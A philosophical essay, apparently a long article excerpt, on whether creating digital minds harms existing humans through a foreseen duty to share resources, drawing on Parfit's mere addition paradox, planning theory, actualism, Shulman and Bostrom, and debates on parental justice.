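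People with circular preferences can lose out in a similar way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alex prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar each time to swap his computer for one he prefers. After three swaps he has his original computer and three dollars less. The comparison is a little unfair to the naive planner, because her choices have produced 900 good lives, while Alex has gained nothing. People with different views of population ethics disagree about whether those lives make up for the humans' loss.

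A *sophisticated* planner starts with the last choice and works backwards. She sees that once the minds exist, she will count them and make the transfer. Creating them therefore leads to 80, so she rules out Creation without transfer and compares 80 with 100. If she counts only the humans now, she doesn't create the minds.

*Partha Dasgupta. Time and the Generations*, a review of Dasgupta's book, quotes his description of parents who think like this. They give less weight to the well-being of children they might have than to their own well-being, but they know "in advance that they will want to share resources" equally with any children they do have. His theory therefore recommends a smaller population, with more consumption per person, than total utilitarianism does.

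Foreseeing the duty to share doesn't necessarily lead someone to refrain from creating digital minds. A sophisticated utilitarian would create them knowing exactly how much existing humans would lose. If foresight does lead people to refrain, each human ends up at 100, though 105 was physically possible.

A *resolute* planner tries to get the extra five points. She plans to keep everything, creates the minds, and sticks to her plan when the time comes to share. The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen argue that it can be rational to stick to a plan even when another action would now serve one's concerns better. Their best-known test case is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon that will make her ill for a day. The money arrives before she has to drink. By the afternoon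 she will have no reason to drink, and because she can foresee this, she may be unable to form the intention. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that she should drink the toxin if adopting the plan served her well, since people who reason this way get the million, but others find this conclusion impossible to accept.

### Planning to neglect a duty

Even if Gauthier and McClennen are right about the toxin, their argument does little to support the resolute humans. The person who drinks the toxin gets her million by accepting a day's illness herself, whereas the humans get their extra five points only if 900 others go without 20 points each. McClennen's summary in *Connections* (2012) describes resolute choice as a pragmatic solution to the specific problem of staying consistent over time when one's way of evaluating options doesn't fit standard decision theory. Solving that problem doesn't show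 that it is permissible to make others bear the loss.

Michael Bratman's theory of planning is even less favourable to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks planners face a general pressure to stick to a plan as long as there is no problem with it, and should take seriously how they will see matters when the plan is complete. If humans have a duty to transfer resources, a plan not to do so has an obvious problem. When they look back, they will also judge the plan as members of a population of 1,000, by a standard that makes it a mistake.

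The minds' lives at 60 are good, and nobody would have created them without the plan. A resolute planner could argue that they therefore have no grounds for complaint, but Broome's parents could say the same to a second child at level 1 while the elder was at 6. Few people would accept this from parents who could have treated their children equally, even if they had the second child only because they planned to treat the two unequally.

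In *Lives and well-being*, Dasgupta (1988) asked whether parents who could bind themselves to such an arrangement before the child existed would be justified in doing so. Broome thinks the most plausible answer is no. The family will include the second child however the parents treat it, so they should choose between favouritism and equality according to what is better for the larger family, even if they choose before conception. By the same reasoning, humans who decide how to treat digital minds before creating them must already take the minds' interests into account.

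This objection applies to a plan to stop sharing, but not to a plan to stop creating minds. Warren Quinn imagined a "self-torturer" who wears a device that delivers an electric current. Each week he is offered $10,000 to move up one setting, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each move looks worthwhile, yet the highest settings are agony. His best strategy seems to be choosing a stopping point and keeping to it. Humans who repeat the two-step argument are in a similar position, because each new batch of minds looks harmless, but each round of sharing lowers human welfare further. If they resolve to create only 900 minds, and perhaps enforce this with a quota, they can limit their losses without wronging anyone who exists.

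### If humans would refuse

The sophisticated planner has so far assumed that humans will do their duty. If she instead predicts that they will refuse, she expects creating the minds to leave humans at 105 rather than 80, so she will create them if she counts only the humans. Creation harms humans only if they honour the minds' claim, so the only victims are the minds, who stay at 60.

It is controversial whether an agent may treat her own future wrongdoing as a fixed fact when deciding what to do now. *Actualists* think that what she ought to do depends on what she would in fact do later, while *possibilists* think it depends on what she could do. (This actualism concerns future acts. It is a separate view from weak and strong actualism, which concern whose welfare counts.)

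The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) is Professor Procrastinate. A student needs comments on a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees to read it and does, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, someone else will give mediocre comments, and the student will get a second-rate job. If she agrees but never reads it, the student will get no job. The professor could read the paper, but if she agreed to, she would freely choose not to. Possibilists think she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing she can do, while actualists think she ought to decline.

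The choice about digital minds has the same structure for someone who thinks that creating them and sharing is best, not creating them is second best, and creating them but refusing to share is worst. If humans would refuse to share, actualists would say that humans ought not to create the minds. Possibilists would say that humans still ought to create them, because they ought to create them and share.

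Both positions have awkward consequences. Possibilists require humans to create the minds and share with them, but humans who only created them would bring about the worst outcome, with 900 beings whom they treat unjustly. Actualism lets people escape obligations by having a bad character. Selfish humans would have no duty to create the minds and share with them, because they wouldn't share. This may not seem very troubling, since many people doubt that anyone has a duty to create good lives. It is worse when humans count only their own welfare, because their readiness to wrong the minds is then what makes creating them acceptable.

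In practice, the two sides may often give the same advice. Possibilists can say that the professor ought, unconditionally, to agree and read the paper, but ought to decline *given* that she won't read it. They can also distinguish what someone ought to do from what others should advise. Fred Feldman's example is a child who always does the opposite of what people tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right, even though he ought to. Likewise, an adviser who was sure that her government would never share with digital minds could advise against creating them, whichever theory was correct.

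A more moderate position, called *securitism*, treats a future failing as fixed only if the agent can't prevent it now. Cohen and Timmerman's *Probabilism* explains that a course of action is *securable* for someone if she can form an intention now that would lead her to carry it out. If humans could resolve today to share with the minds, and would then do so, they can't use their own expected refusal as a premise in deciding whether to create them. If no resolution of theirs would last, they have to treat the refusal as fixed and plan around it. This seems sensible for choices that may be years apart, since a different legislature might be in power by the time the minds need help.

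It also matters who would refuse to share. The owner of a company that makes digital minds can't decide what the other 99 humans will do. Even possibilists can let her treat the others' refusal as a fact, since possibilism concerns what she herself is able to do. But she would still be creating 900 beings knowing that others would wrong them.

### When nobody knows whether humans will share

Humans may not know whether they will make the transfer. Let *p* be the probability that they do. In the original case, each human's expected loss from creating the minds is 20*p* points. In the variant with gains, each human gains 5 points if there is no transfer and loses 20 if there is, so the expected change is 5 − 25*p*. This is positive when *p* is below one in five.

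| Probability of transfer | Expected human welfare, original case | Expected human welfare, variant with gains | Expected welfare of each mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 105 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 98 | 102.5 | 62 |
| 0.2 | 96 | 100 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 92.5 | 70 |
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Someone who considers only the interests of humans will therefore favour creating digital minds if humans are unlikely to fulfil their duty to share resources, and oppose it if humans are likely to. A campaign to make people more considerate towards digital minds would strengthen that person's case against creating any.

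A single number also hides the reason for the uncertainty, so a planner who looks only at what humans stand to lose can't tell the following two situations apart. Suppose first that there is only a 10% chance that the systems in question have interests that count morally, and that if they do, humans will certainly find out and share. Then *p* is 0.1, each human's expected welfare is 102.5, and there is no risk that humans will wrong anyone by refusing. Now suppose the systems certainly have such interests, but there is only a 10% chance that humans will care. Expected human welfare is again 102.5, but the expected number of minds that humans will wrong is 810.

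### Laws that tie humans' hands

Humans who want to stay at 105 might try to prevent any transfers in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways people control their future selves. They can change their incentives, as the woman saving for retirement could by joining a pension scheme that penalises early withdrawal. Or they can take away their own power to choose, as Odysseus did when he had his companions tie him to the mast and resist his attempts to get free, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A tax on gifts to digital minds would be a measure of the first type, and a constitutional ban would be closer to the second.

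But Odysseus had himself tied up because he knew the song would lead him astray. Humans who bind themselves now would be preventing themselves from acting on a claim that they would later recognize as just.

A ban on sharing resources with digital minds would not necessarily remove the duty to share. Legislatures can repeal most laws, and if humans owe the minds a transfer, they presumably also owe them the repeal of a law that forbids it. If repeal were impossible, the humans who lived under the ban would have an excuse for not sharing, but those who passed it would not.

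A law could also commit humans to share, which would raise *p* to 1. The choice would then be between 100 for the humans alone and 80 for everyone. Someone who counted only the humans would not create the minds. Someone who also valued the minds' lives could create them without worrying that people would later refuse to help. Unlike a ban on sharing, this law would require humans to give the minds what they would owe them anyway.

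### A bargain that looks good beforehand

Shulman and Bostrom hope for a compromise that would suit both sides. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and splitting them so that super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%. For a total utilitarian, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. For humans, it might be more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds could make the world so rich that even 0.01% would be a vast fortune. People who are unsure which moral view is right, or who just want to avoid a conflict, therefore have a reason to support the split in advance.

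The running case has no such wealth, so it allows no comparable bargain. In the variant with gains, the full transfer gives the minds 7.2 points for every point the humans lose. If humans kept half of their five-point gain and passed on the rest at that rate, they would be at 102.5 and the minds at 62. Every human would prefer this to No creation. But total welfare would be 66,050, about 83% of the total under the full transfer, and the minds would still be far below the humans.

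Shulman and Bostrom also distinguish between a compromise that is attractive *ex ante*, before the minds exist, and one that is permissible *ex post*, when someone has to carry it out. Before creation, the split protects each side from the risk of getting nothing. Afterwards, that risk may have passed, and super-beneficiaries could still get more well-being out of the humans' 0.01% than the humans do. A strict utilitarian would then have to take that share from the humans, even if the agreement had seemed sensible when it was made. A further practical difficulty is that humans would have to rely on the agreement when highly capable machines far outnumbered them.

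To test whether a compromise is permissible once the digital minds exist, Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether people would accept it if the newcomers weren't digital. They propose that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. They add that many digital minds will differ from humans in ways that matter morally. Still, it is hard to imagine anyone defending a law that kept 900 biological people at 62 and their neighbours at 102.5 because the neighbours were there first.

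In support of protecting humans, Shulman and Bostrom point out that societies look after minorities who are expensive to support, such as elderly and disabled people, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. Most of these examples support a safety net for humans who would otherwise have nothing. They don't support letting humans stay better off than digital minds, since people don't usually justify care for the elderly by saying that the elderly should have more than everyone else. The Royal Family is the exception, but it is also the most disputed example.

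### Minds made to agree

The compromise would be more secure if the digital minds wanted to uphold it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority have high welfare and want to preserve the compromise, including when they design later generations. They think the minds' endorsement would also strengthen the moral case for it.

They then ask whether it is wrong to engineer the minds' preferences to ensure that they consent. Hardly anyone objects when parents teach their children to respect existing institutions, but many more people would object if parents altered an embryo's genes to ensure that the child would respect them. Part of the worry is that altering the genes shapes a person's will while bypassing it entirely.

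Shulman and Bostrom give two reasons why the worry may be weaker for digital minds. The first is that a programmer may have no natural default. She has to give the mind some preferences, so she might as well choose ones with good consequences. But she can still do wrong by choosing the preferences that make the mind easiest to exploit.

The other reason is that an engineered human might have deeper desires that conflicted with the ones her parents chose, leaving her feeling guilty or thwarted, whereas a digital mind could be more unified. Its makers might add respect for human interests with a "light touch" that didn't interfere with the rest of its life. This addresses the danger that the mind would suffer from its loyalty, but it doesn't show that the mind has received a fair share, because a mind can be at peace with itself at level 60 when it could have been at 80.

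However, on theories that equate well-being with getting what one wants, a mind that wants humans to keep their privileges is better off when they do, so its well-being might rise above 60 without any transfer.

Consent normally matters because the person could have said no. Here, the people who benefit from the minds' agreement would have guaranteed it before the minds existed. They could use the same technique to create minds who were happy for humans to keep nearly all of the world's resources, or only 0.01% of them, so the minds' agreement can't show which division is fair.

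## Whether blocking the first step defeats the two-step argument

The simplest way for humans to stay at 100 is to create no digital minds. They then don't need to neglect a duty or engineer anyone's consent. Suppose they accept a moral ban on creating digital minds because they foresee having to share resources with them. Whether the ban defeats the two-step argument depends on which of three conclusions someone draws from the argument.

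1. Creation with transfer is a better outcome than No creation.
2. Humans may create the digital minds and then share with them.
3. If the minds exist, humans owe them the transfer, even though it leaves humans worse off than if the minds had never existed.

The ban directly contradicts only the claim that humans may create the minds. Someone who accepts the ban can still agree that a permissible act followed by a required one is permissible as a whole, because they deny that creating the minds is permissible when a duty to share will follow.

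A ban on the first step does not change which outcome is better, unless the reason for the ban also makes one of the outcomes worse. Many people would refuse to kill one person to save five, although they agree that five deaths are worse than one. Similarly, someone can think that a world with 1,000 beings at 80 would be better and still think it wrong to bring that world about.

The ban doesn't contradict the claim about what humans owe to existing minds, since that duty is the reason for the ban.

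### Parfit's "trick" objection

In his 1986 essay, Parfit imagined a critic who accuses him of "a kind of trick". The critic points out that Parfit calls the extra people's existence bad for no one when he compares A with A+, but that the original group is worse off in B. The critic concludes that adding the extra people was bad for the original group. This is essentially the reply about digital minds, except that the critic doesn't claim a duty causes the loss.

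Parfit answered by changing which world is actual. Suppose that A+ was the real state of the world in some past century and that A was only a possibility. He thought most people could not honestly say that it would have been better if the worse-off group had never existed. Now suppose that A+ never turned into B. It is hard to deny that such a change would have been for the better. In this version neither group was there first, and the worse-off group took nothing from the others, because no change took place.

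This is a good answer if the question is which outcome is better. A ranking of whole histories presumably doesn't depend on which one is real, so a judgement people reach looking back should also hold when they look ahead.

It is much less helpful to humans who have yet to decide whether to create the minds. Parfit asks whether the minds' existence was bad for anyone from the standpoint of a world in which nobody has shared. The answer is different from the standpoint of Creation with transfer, because each human there would have been 20 points better off without the minds. Humans who know they will do their duty know that creating the minds would put them in that world.

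Looking back may also make people too reluctant to find a reason against creation. A couple who can't wish that their third child had never been born may still have had good reasons to stop at two. Their attachment to the child doesn't show that those reasons were bad. Similarly, people who would not wish existing digital minds away could have had good reason not to create them.

### When sharing is also an option

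Boonin-Vail (1996), in *Don't stop thinking about tomorrow*, argued that the serious challenge comes from a variation on Parfit's paradox, and that this variation has a solution. As Parfit explained in his reply, the variation is about choices. For digital minds, it consists of three judgements that seem plausible but inconsistent:

- Creating the minds and sharing is a worse choice than not creating them.
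- Creating the minds and not sharing is no worse a choice than not creating them.
- Creating the minds and sharing is a better choice than creating them and not sharing.

Boonin-Vail argues that the judgement about not sharing holds only when sharing is impossible. If humans can share, creating the minds and leaving them at 60 is a worse choice than not creating them. Humans can then believe, without contradiction, that they should create no minds.

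Parfit agreed that the moral comparison between two choices can depend on what else someone could do. In his simpler example, you can either save a stranger's arm at great sacrifice to yourself or do nothing. Saving the arm is admirable, but doing nothing is permissible. Now suppose you could also save both of the stranger's arms with the same sacrifice. Saving only one would be wrong, because you could save the other without sacrificing anything more, but doing nothing would still be permissible. The extra option makes saving one arm a worse choice than doing nothing, though it was a better choice before.

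The example shows that menu-dependence makes sense, but saving the second arm requires no extra sacrifice, whereas raising the digital minds from 60 to 80 takes 20 points from each human. If saving the second arm meant losing one of your own, it might be permissible to save only one. So creating the minds and leaving them at 60 is wrong only if humans have a duty to share despite the loss, as the second step claims.

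*Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* (Arrhenius 2022) quotes a principle from Gregory Kavka that would rule out Boonin-Vail's solution. If act A is permissible when the only alternative is B, and B is permissible when the only alternative is C, then A is permissible when all three are available. Applied to digital minds, this is almost the two-step argument. Humans may share with the minds they create rather than not share, and may create minds they can't help rather than create none, so they may create minds and share with them when all three options are available.

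Arrhenius rejects Kavka's principle because of Parfit's case of the woman who could have a child with a mild disability. The principle implies that she may have the child with the disability even when she could easily have prevented it. That seems wrong, so a defender of the two-step argument can't rely on the principle to get from claims about outcomes to claims about choices.

### A reason not to create

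Parfit denied that this solution removes the original puzzle. Showing that a belief is consistent doesn't show that it is true, so people who think it wrong to create the larger population still need a reason to think so. Nobody is entitled to believe, for example, that Queen Victoria had an even number of hairs on her head at her coronation just because no one has given them a reason to doubt it.

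The most obvious reason is that B is a worse outcome than A, but the original paradox puts this in doubt. Boonin-Vail also appealed to Narveson's person-affecting view, which Parfit called a good idea that fails. Many policies affect who will be born, so using up natural resources could greatly lower the quality of life in the distant future without making any particular person worse off, yet there would still be a reason not to do it. Parfit thought this counted against a person-affecting view of acts as much as against a person-affecting view of outcomes.

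Boonin-Vail also suggested choosing A as the safe option, because Parfit's argument shows at most that B is not worse than A, so A is at least as good and may be better. Parfit replied that related arguments lead to the stronger conclusion that B is better. One starts from a benign addition, as in the variant with gains. If Creation without transfer is better than No creation in that variant, and Creation with transfer is better still, then No creation is no longer the safe option.

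Parfit concluded that Boonin-Vail needed a reason why bringing about B would be wrong *even if* B were better. Such a reason could come from a constraint, a moral rule against certain acts even when they would have better results. But Parfit pointed out that there is no constraint against having more than two children. He found it hard to see why it would be wrong for everyone to have four if the outcome would be better.

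This reply is weaker against a ban on digital minds than against a limit on family size. The same 100 humans exist in all three outcomes, so it is clear who would lose. Parfit's example of natural resources shows that something besides losses to particular people must matter, but those losses may still matter too. Parfit himself appealed to such losses. To make one version of his argument more persuasive, he assumed that the better-off people would have been worse off if the others had never existed. Robert Adams and Larry Temkin objected that he had elsewhere told readers to ignore such considerations. Parfit admitted that his argument could not essentially depend on them, but thought he could fairly use a case in which the judgement was so hard to deny.

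In his example, everyone also chooses to have four children, whereas the company that creates 900 digital minds imposes a loss of 20 points on 99 people who had no say. A constraint against imposing large losses on others without their consent could forbid this, even if the outcome would be better. That constraint supports banning one company from going ahead alone, but not banning creation that all 100 humans agree to.

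Arrhenius thinks Parfit's demand for a reason begs the question. On one understanding of "better", calling A better than B just means that one ought to choose A when those are the only two options. Someone can then say that A is better without accepting the other claims that produce the paradox, or appeal directly to facts about the people involved without ranking the outcomes. For digital minds, the fact that each human would lose a fifth of her welfare could be a reason against creation. This answers the objection that there is no reason for a ban, but it doesn't show that the reason outweighs 900 good lives.

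### A proof about choices

Arrhenius nevertheless proves that a similar paradox arises for choices. His proof can be adapted to the variant with gains by adding a fourth outcome, in which humans and digital minds are all at 81.

1. It is wrong to put everyone at 80, because humans could put the same 1,000 beings at 81.
2. If it is wrong to put everyone at 80, it is wrong to leave humans at 105 and the minds at 60, which is less equal and has a lower average.
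3. If it is wrong to leave humans at 105 and the minds at 60, it is wrong to create no minds, because each human would then have only 100.
4. If it is wrong to create no minds, it is wrong to create them and put everyone at 81, because a small population with excellent lives is at least as acceptable a choice as a large one with worse lives.

Every option is then wrong. Arrhenius thinks that a plausible morality must always leave people something permissible to do, so at least one of these claims must be false. (In his own version, the large population in the last claim has lives barely worth living, which makes the claim much harder to reject than it is at 81.)

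Someone who favours a ban can reject the claim that links leaving the minds at 60 with not creating them. Leaving them at 60 is wrong because humans fail to help beings they could have helped, but if humans create no minds, they fail nobody in this way. Arrhenius accepts that this link is the weakest part of the proof and may be too insensitive to the other options available. But he also describes a more complicated proof that replaces the link with two claims he finds very hard to deny: that it is wrong to add enough horrible lives when one could add good ones instead, and that it is wrong to give one person a tiny benefit when one could give a huge benefit to a vast number of people. Menu-dependence therefore makes a ban on digital minds consistent in the running case, but it does not resolve the paradoxes of population ethics.

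### The order of considering the options

Menu-dependent judgements may also depend on the order in which someone considers the options. Stewart's *Path Independence and a Persistent Paradox of Population Ethics* examines a requirement called *path independence*. Suppose people divide their options into groups, discard the impermissible ones in each group, and then choose from those that remain. Path independence requires the result to be the same however they divide the options.

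In the original case, someone who favours a ban might judge that only No creation is permissible when all three outcomes are available. Suppose a committee with this view compares the outcomes in pairs. It first compares No creation with Creation with transfer, and discards Creation with transfer because each human loses 20 points. It then compares No creation with Creation without transfer, and both seem permissible when they are the only two options. The committee therefore permits humans to create the minds and keep everything, which it judged impermissible when all three outcomes were available. Stewart proves that nobody can satisfy path independence and keep the usual judgements about all three pairs.

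The foreseen duty gives the humans a good answer to this problem. The committee can't make sharing impossible by deciding against it. Humans will still be able to share once the minds exist, so No creation and Creation without transfer are never their only options.

Stewart reports that Johann Frick takes a similar position. On Frick's view, someone who knows that all three options will be on offer at some point should judge them as if they were all on offer at once. Given this foresight, his view satisfies path independence but no longer implies that mere addition is always permissible, which is what the reply to the two-step argument requires. If humans don't foresee that they will be able to share, the conflict with path independence remains.

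### Can the options change which outcome is better?

Frick also thinks that the ranking of outcomes depends on which options are available. As Stewart explains, Frick holds that A+ is unjust when an equal outcome is available, and that this injustice makes A+ a worse outcome than it would otherwise be. When all three are available, he ranks A first, B second and A+ last. On that ranking, the first step of the two-step argument would fail even as a claim about outcomes.

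Others have defended similar ideas. Roberts (2020), in *Is a person-affecting solution to the nonidentity problem impossible?*, answers objections to the view that a third outcome can affect whether one outcome is morally worse than another. Temkin has argued that the same inequality can count differently depending on what it is compared with. Weber (2007), in *Is equality essentially comparative?*, rejects both Temkin's view and the argument Temkin builds on it that "better than" is not transitive.

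Parfit, by contrast, held that the other available options affect which choice is better, but not which outcome is better. His position seems more natural for digital minds. If humans could send a supply ship to the minds' server and don't, they behave worse than if no ship could reach it, but it isn't obvious that the world is also worse.

Someone who thinks injustice is bad in itself can still disagree. If new good lives add no value, even a little injustice might make Creation without transfer worse than No creation in the original case. In the variant with gains, the injustice would have to outweigh a gain of 500 points for humans. Stewart warns that without some limit on when the options can change the ranking, one could make any pattern of choices look consistent, so the theory would rule nothing out.

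### Worse because of what comes next

In a 2012 conference paper, Rendall gave a different reason for thinking that A+ is worse when sharing is possible. He imagined a world in which one man, Robinson, has a life well worth living. Someone could add a million people who work ten hours a day in chilly sweatshops and whose lives are barely worth living. If Robinson then had to work too, all 1,000,001 people could have heating, padded chairs and a radio.

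Rendall believed that Robinson's good life is better than any number of lives in sweatshops, even heated ones. But once the workers exist, it would be wrong to leave them in the cold for Robinson's sake. On this view, adding the workers is bad because it would then be right to bring about a worse outcome. Rendall saw nothing wrong with adding workers whom nobody could help.

He compared this to making a promise. He plans to give a coin to Oxfam, but on a whim promises his daughter some chewing gum. They both smile, and nothing bad has happened yet. But because breaking the promise would now do more harm than keeping it, his best option is to buy the gum, which is worse than giving the coin to Oxfam would have been before he made the promise.

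This resembles the reply to the two-step argument, but it needs an independent reason to think the final outcome is worse than the original one. Parfit warned in 1986 that people can't reject A+ merely because it is worse than B and they think B is worse than A, since the paradox puts in question the belief that B is worse than A. Rendall's reason is that no number of lives below the threshold for a good enough life is worth a single life above it.

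That reason may not apply to the first 900 digital minds. The transfer leaves everyone at 80, which could easily be above the threshold. If the threshold were 70, Rendall's argument would not count against the first round of creation and sharing, but it would count against the next, which would bring everyone down to 65.

It is also unclear whether an *outcome* can be worse because of what it leads to. If Creation without transfer is a whole history in which humans never share, it is an alternative to Creation with transfer and doesn't lead to it. The act of creating the minds can lead to a transfer, so Rendall's proposal works better as an objection to that act than as a ranking of outcomes. Rendall dropped the proposal in the version he published in 2015, where he ranked the unequal world as at least as good as the original one.

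### Minds that already exist

Once the digital minds are running, a ban on creating them comes too late to protect humans from the duty to share with them. Humans can then only choose between keeping what they have and sharing it, which is the choice in the second step. The reasons for sharing don't depend on how the minds came to exist.

Rendall's 2012 paper has the same implication. He advised against adding people when doing so would make it right to move to a worse outcome, but said that anyone with "the bad luck" to be in the unequal world already should redistribute. In 2015 he explained that creating people with poor lives has minimal value, but that helping such people has great value. Someone can therefore see no point in creating digital minds and still think it very important to help those that exist.

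Humans can't recover No creation by deleting the minds. The 900 minds would still have lived, and humans would have cut their lives short to avoid sharing. Deletion isn't justified by the rise in average welfare among those still alive, from 64 to 100. Parfit noted in 1986 that if a higher average among the people living at a given time is better, then it would have been better if everyone except the best-off had dropped dead, a conclusion he called absurd. Switching the minds off without deleting them would be less drastic, but a mind that nobody ever restarts loses just as much of its future.

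Suppose that 99 humans respect the ban and one company breaks it. As in the pond case, the 99 have a complaint against the creator but not against the minds. If humans owed nothing to wrongly created minds, each mind's share would depend on an offence that someone else committed before it existed.

Denying digital minds a share of resources might discourage people who would create them for the minds' own sake. It would do little to discourage a company that only wants their labour, and might even encourage it, since nobody could require the company to share its profits with them. So a ban on creating them can't guarantee that humans stay at 100 points. If there is a one in four chance that someone will break the ban and create the 900 minds, and humans would then share with them, each human's expected loss is 5 points.

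If the duty to help a new being fell only on whoever made it, the 99 would owe the minds nothing. But that would also undermine the original reply, which says that creation harms existing humans because they will have to share. If only the creator has to share, the 99 lose nothing through sharing, and foreseeing the duty gives them no reason to want a ban.

Engineers might also create minds by accident, if 900 systems built for some other purpose turn out to have interests. If nobody was careless, the humans have no one to blame for their loss. That doesn't weaken the minds' claim to resources, just as a castaway's need for food doesn't depend on whether someone sank the ship.

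Suppose the accident goes unnoticed, and a company runs the 900 systems for a decade while everyone reasonably believes they are only tools. The reply to the two-step argument gives no reason to condemn their creation, because nobody could have foreseen a duty to share with them. It would be different if the company had good evidence that the systems might have interests and chose not to look into it. Either way, ignorance can excuse humans only for failing to share during that decade. Once humans learn the truth, they face the same choice as if they had known from the start. They may have made plans that relied on keeping their resources, which could justify introducing the transfer gradually, but not refusing it.

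In reality, people might learn only that the systems probably have interests, or that there is some chance they do. Humans certainly lose 2,000 points from the transfer, while the gain of 18,000 exists only if the minds' welfare counts. On a simple test of expected welfare, sharing is worthwhile if the probability that their welfare counts is above one in nine. Below that, humans might still owe the systems help that requires less sacrifice, or an effort to find out more.

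A ban can still be useful after the first minds exist. Rendall thought people in the unequal world should redistribute and also try to reduce the birth rate, so that more of the next generation would have good enough lives. For digital minds, this would mean sharing with the 900 and creating no more. The 900 would have as much reason as the humans to support such a ban, since another round would lower everyone from 80 to 65.

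## Who should pay for new claimants: the case of human children

Human children also have claims that other people must meet, and their parents usually know this in advance. If a foreseeable duty to share makes creating digital minds a harm, it seems to make having a baby a harm too. This may count against the reply to the two-step argument, because hardly anyone thinks parents wrong their neighbours by having a baby.

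Philosophers who write about *parental justice*, the fair division of the costs of children between parents and everyone else, disagree about how serious this problem is. Some think parents should bear the whole cost, so they could accept what the reply implies about babies. Others think everyone should share the cost, but for reasons that may not apply to digital minds.

### Care and fair shares

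Olsaretti divides the cost of a child into two parts. The *costs of care* are the time, energy and money it takes to raise a child to independence. The *costs of added members* come from the new person's claims as an adult, including a claim to a fair share of whatever justice requires people to divide. If everyone who ever lives has a right to an equal share of the world's natural resources, each additional person reduces the others' shares unless she also adds to the stock. *Children as public goods at what cost* therefore describes having children as creating costly entitlements that either parents or society must meet.

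Digital minds may need very little care. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a copied mind is fully developed from the start, whereas humans need nine months to produce "a drooling baby". In the running case, the minds have good lives at level 60 before anyone helps them. Each human therefore gives up 20 points because there are more members to share with, not because the new minds need care.

The debate about children is mostly about the costs of care, which makes the comparison with digital minds less direct than it looks. According to *Fair Play, Coercion, and the Costs of Children*, most contributors to that debate assume that society should cover the costs of additional adults. Anyone who wants to charge a company for the fair share of resources owed to the minds it creates is therefore asking more of the company than most critics of subsidized childcare ask of parents.

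### The creator-pays view

Olsaretti imagines two adults who each have 30 units of resources. One of them has a child, who later has a child too. Nobody produces anything new.

| | Non-parent | Parent | Child | Grandchild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 30 | | |
| Everyone shares, after the child | 20 | 20 | 20 | |
| Everyone shares, after the grandchild | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Creator pays, after the child | 30 | 0 | 30 | |
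| Creator pays, after the grandchild | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

If everyone shares, the non-parent loses half of what she had. On the *creator-pays view*, which the literature on children calls Parental Provision, she keeps her 30 units, and parents must supply their own children's shares.

Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne defend this view by comparing having a child with using up resources. If the parent had used up 20 of his 30 units, he couldn't demand half of the 40 that remained, because he was only entitled to an equal share at the start. They think it would be just as implausible for him to have a child and then claim that all three people are entitled to 20 each.

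The argument appeals to *luck egalitarians*, who think that society should correct inequalities due to bad luck but not those due to people's own choices. Eric Rakowski argues on such grounds that parents should bear the costs. Paula Casal and Andrew Williams take the milder position that justice sometimes allows a society to share the costs but doesn't require it to. *Should Kids Pay Their Own Way?* (Tomlin 2015) illustrates the thought with a couple who breed two animals so that they can keep the offspring as a pet. Their neighbours clearly don't have to help with the vet's bills.

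The creator-pays view covers only net costs, so it doesn't oppose population growth as such. Bruce Ackerman imagined a million people on a spaceship with a million grains of manna. He thought they may have two million children if they invest well enough to have two million grains when the children come of age. But the creator-pays view implies that parents who can't cover the cost of a child shouldn't have one.

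John Rawls reached a similar conclusion about countries. He thought it would be unjust to make a richer country with a stable population compensate one whose policies had led to large families and lower wealth per head. By the same reasoning, a country that licensed the mass copying of digital minds couldn't expect its neighbours to support the copies.

The view that parents should pay for the claimants they create seems to apply even more strongly to a company that makes digital minds. The company can estimate the costs beforehand, and if it decides not to create the minds, it gives up nothing as important as a family. Thoma (2012), in *Luck Egalitarianism and Procreation*, argues that it seems unacceptable to charge parents the full cost of their children's rights when an unequal society has already put those parents at a disadvantage. Few technology companies could claim to be disadvantaged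 in this way.

As Olsaretti explains, those who think parents should pay for their children can also hold that others must step in when parents can't. They would regard this as an injustice to non-parents that is necessary to avoid a greater injustice to children. Applied to digital minds, this position preserves both the duty to share and the complaint against the creator, as the reply requires. The complaint supports a ban on creating minds without providing for them, which is narrower than a ban on creating them at all.

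### Two objections to making creators pay

In *Children as negative externalities?* (2017), Olsaretti rejects several possible justifications for the creator-pays view. Her handbook chapter gives two reasons to think the view distorts justice.

If each person's fair share is her own parents' responsibility, then ideally she has a claim only against them. Citizens would no longer owe one another fair shares, and people without children would owe nothing to future generations. Someone who adopts this view out of concern for the climate would then have to accept that people without children may consume as much as they like.

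This would be troubling for digital minds too. Suppose the 900 minds have worked alongside humans for thirty years. It would be strange if one mind had a claim to a good life because its creator had prospered, while an identical mind from a poorer company had to rely on emergency help. But the objection is strongest against a rule that lasts for life. A society could instead make the creator pay an entry cost and then treat the minds as full members, who share later gains and losses with everyone else.

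Olsaretti also argues that the view relies on the wrong baseline. Most of what people share comes from cooperation, which depends on earlier generations having had children, whereas the 30 units in the example seem to exist whether or not anyone has children. Non-parents can't claim a right to the benefits of other people's children and then complain that those benefits are smaller than they might have been. They can complain only if they are worse off than they would be with neither the costs nor the benefits of those children. Olsaretti thinks this would rarely happen, so the view would allow almost unlimited population growth.

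By the same reasoning, humans in the variant with gains can complain about losing 20 points, not 25, because the extra five came from the minds' work. But Olsaretti's objection doesn't remove the complaint, since the humans would have had 100 points without digital minds.

### Do new claimants pay their way?

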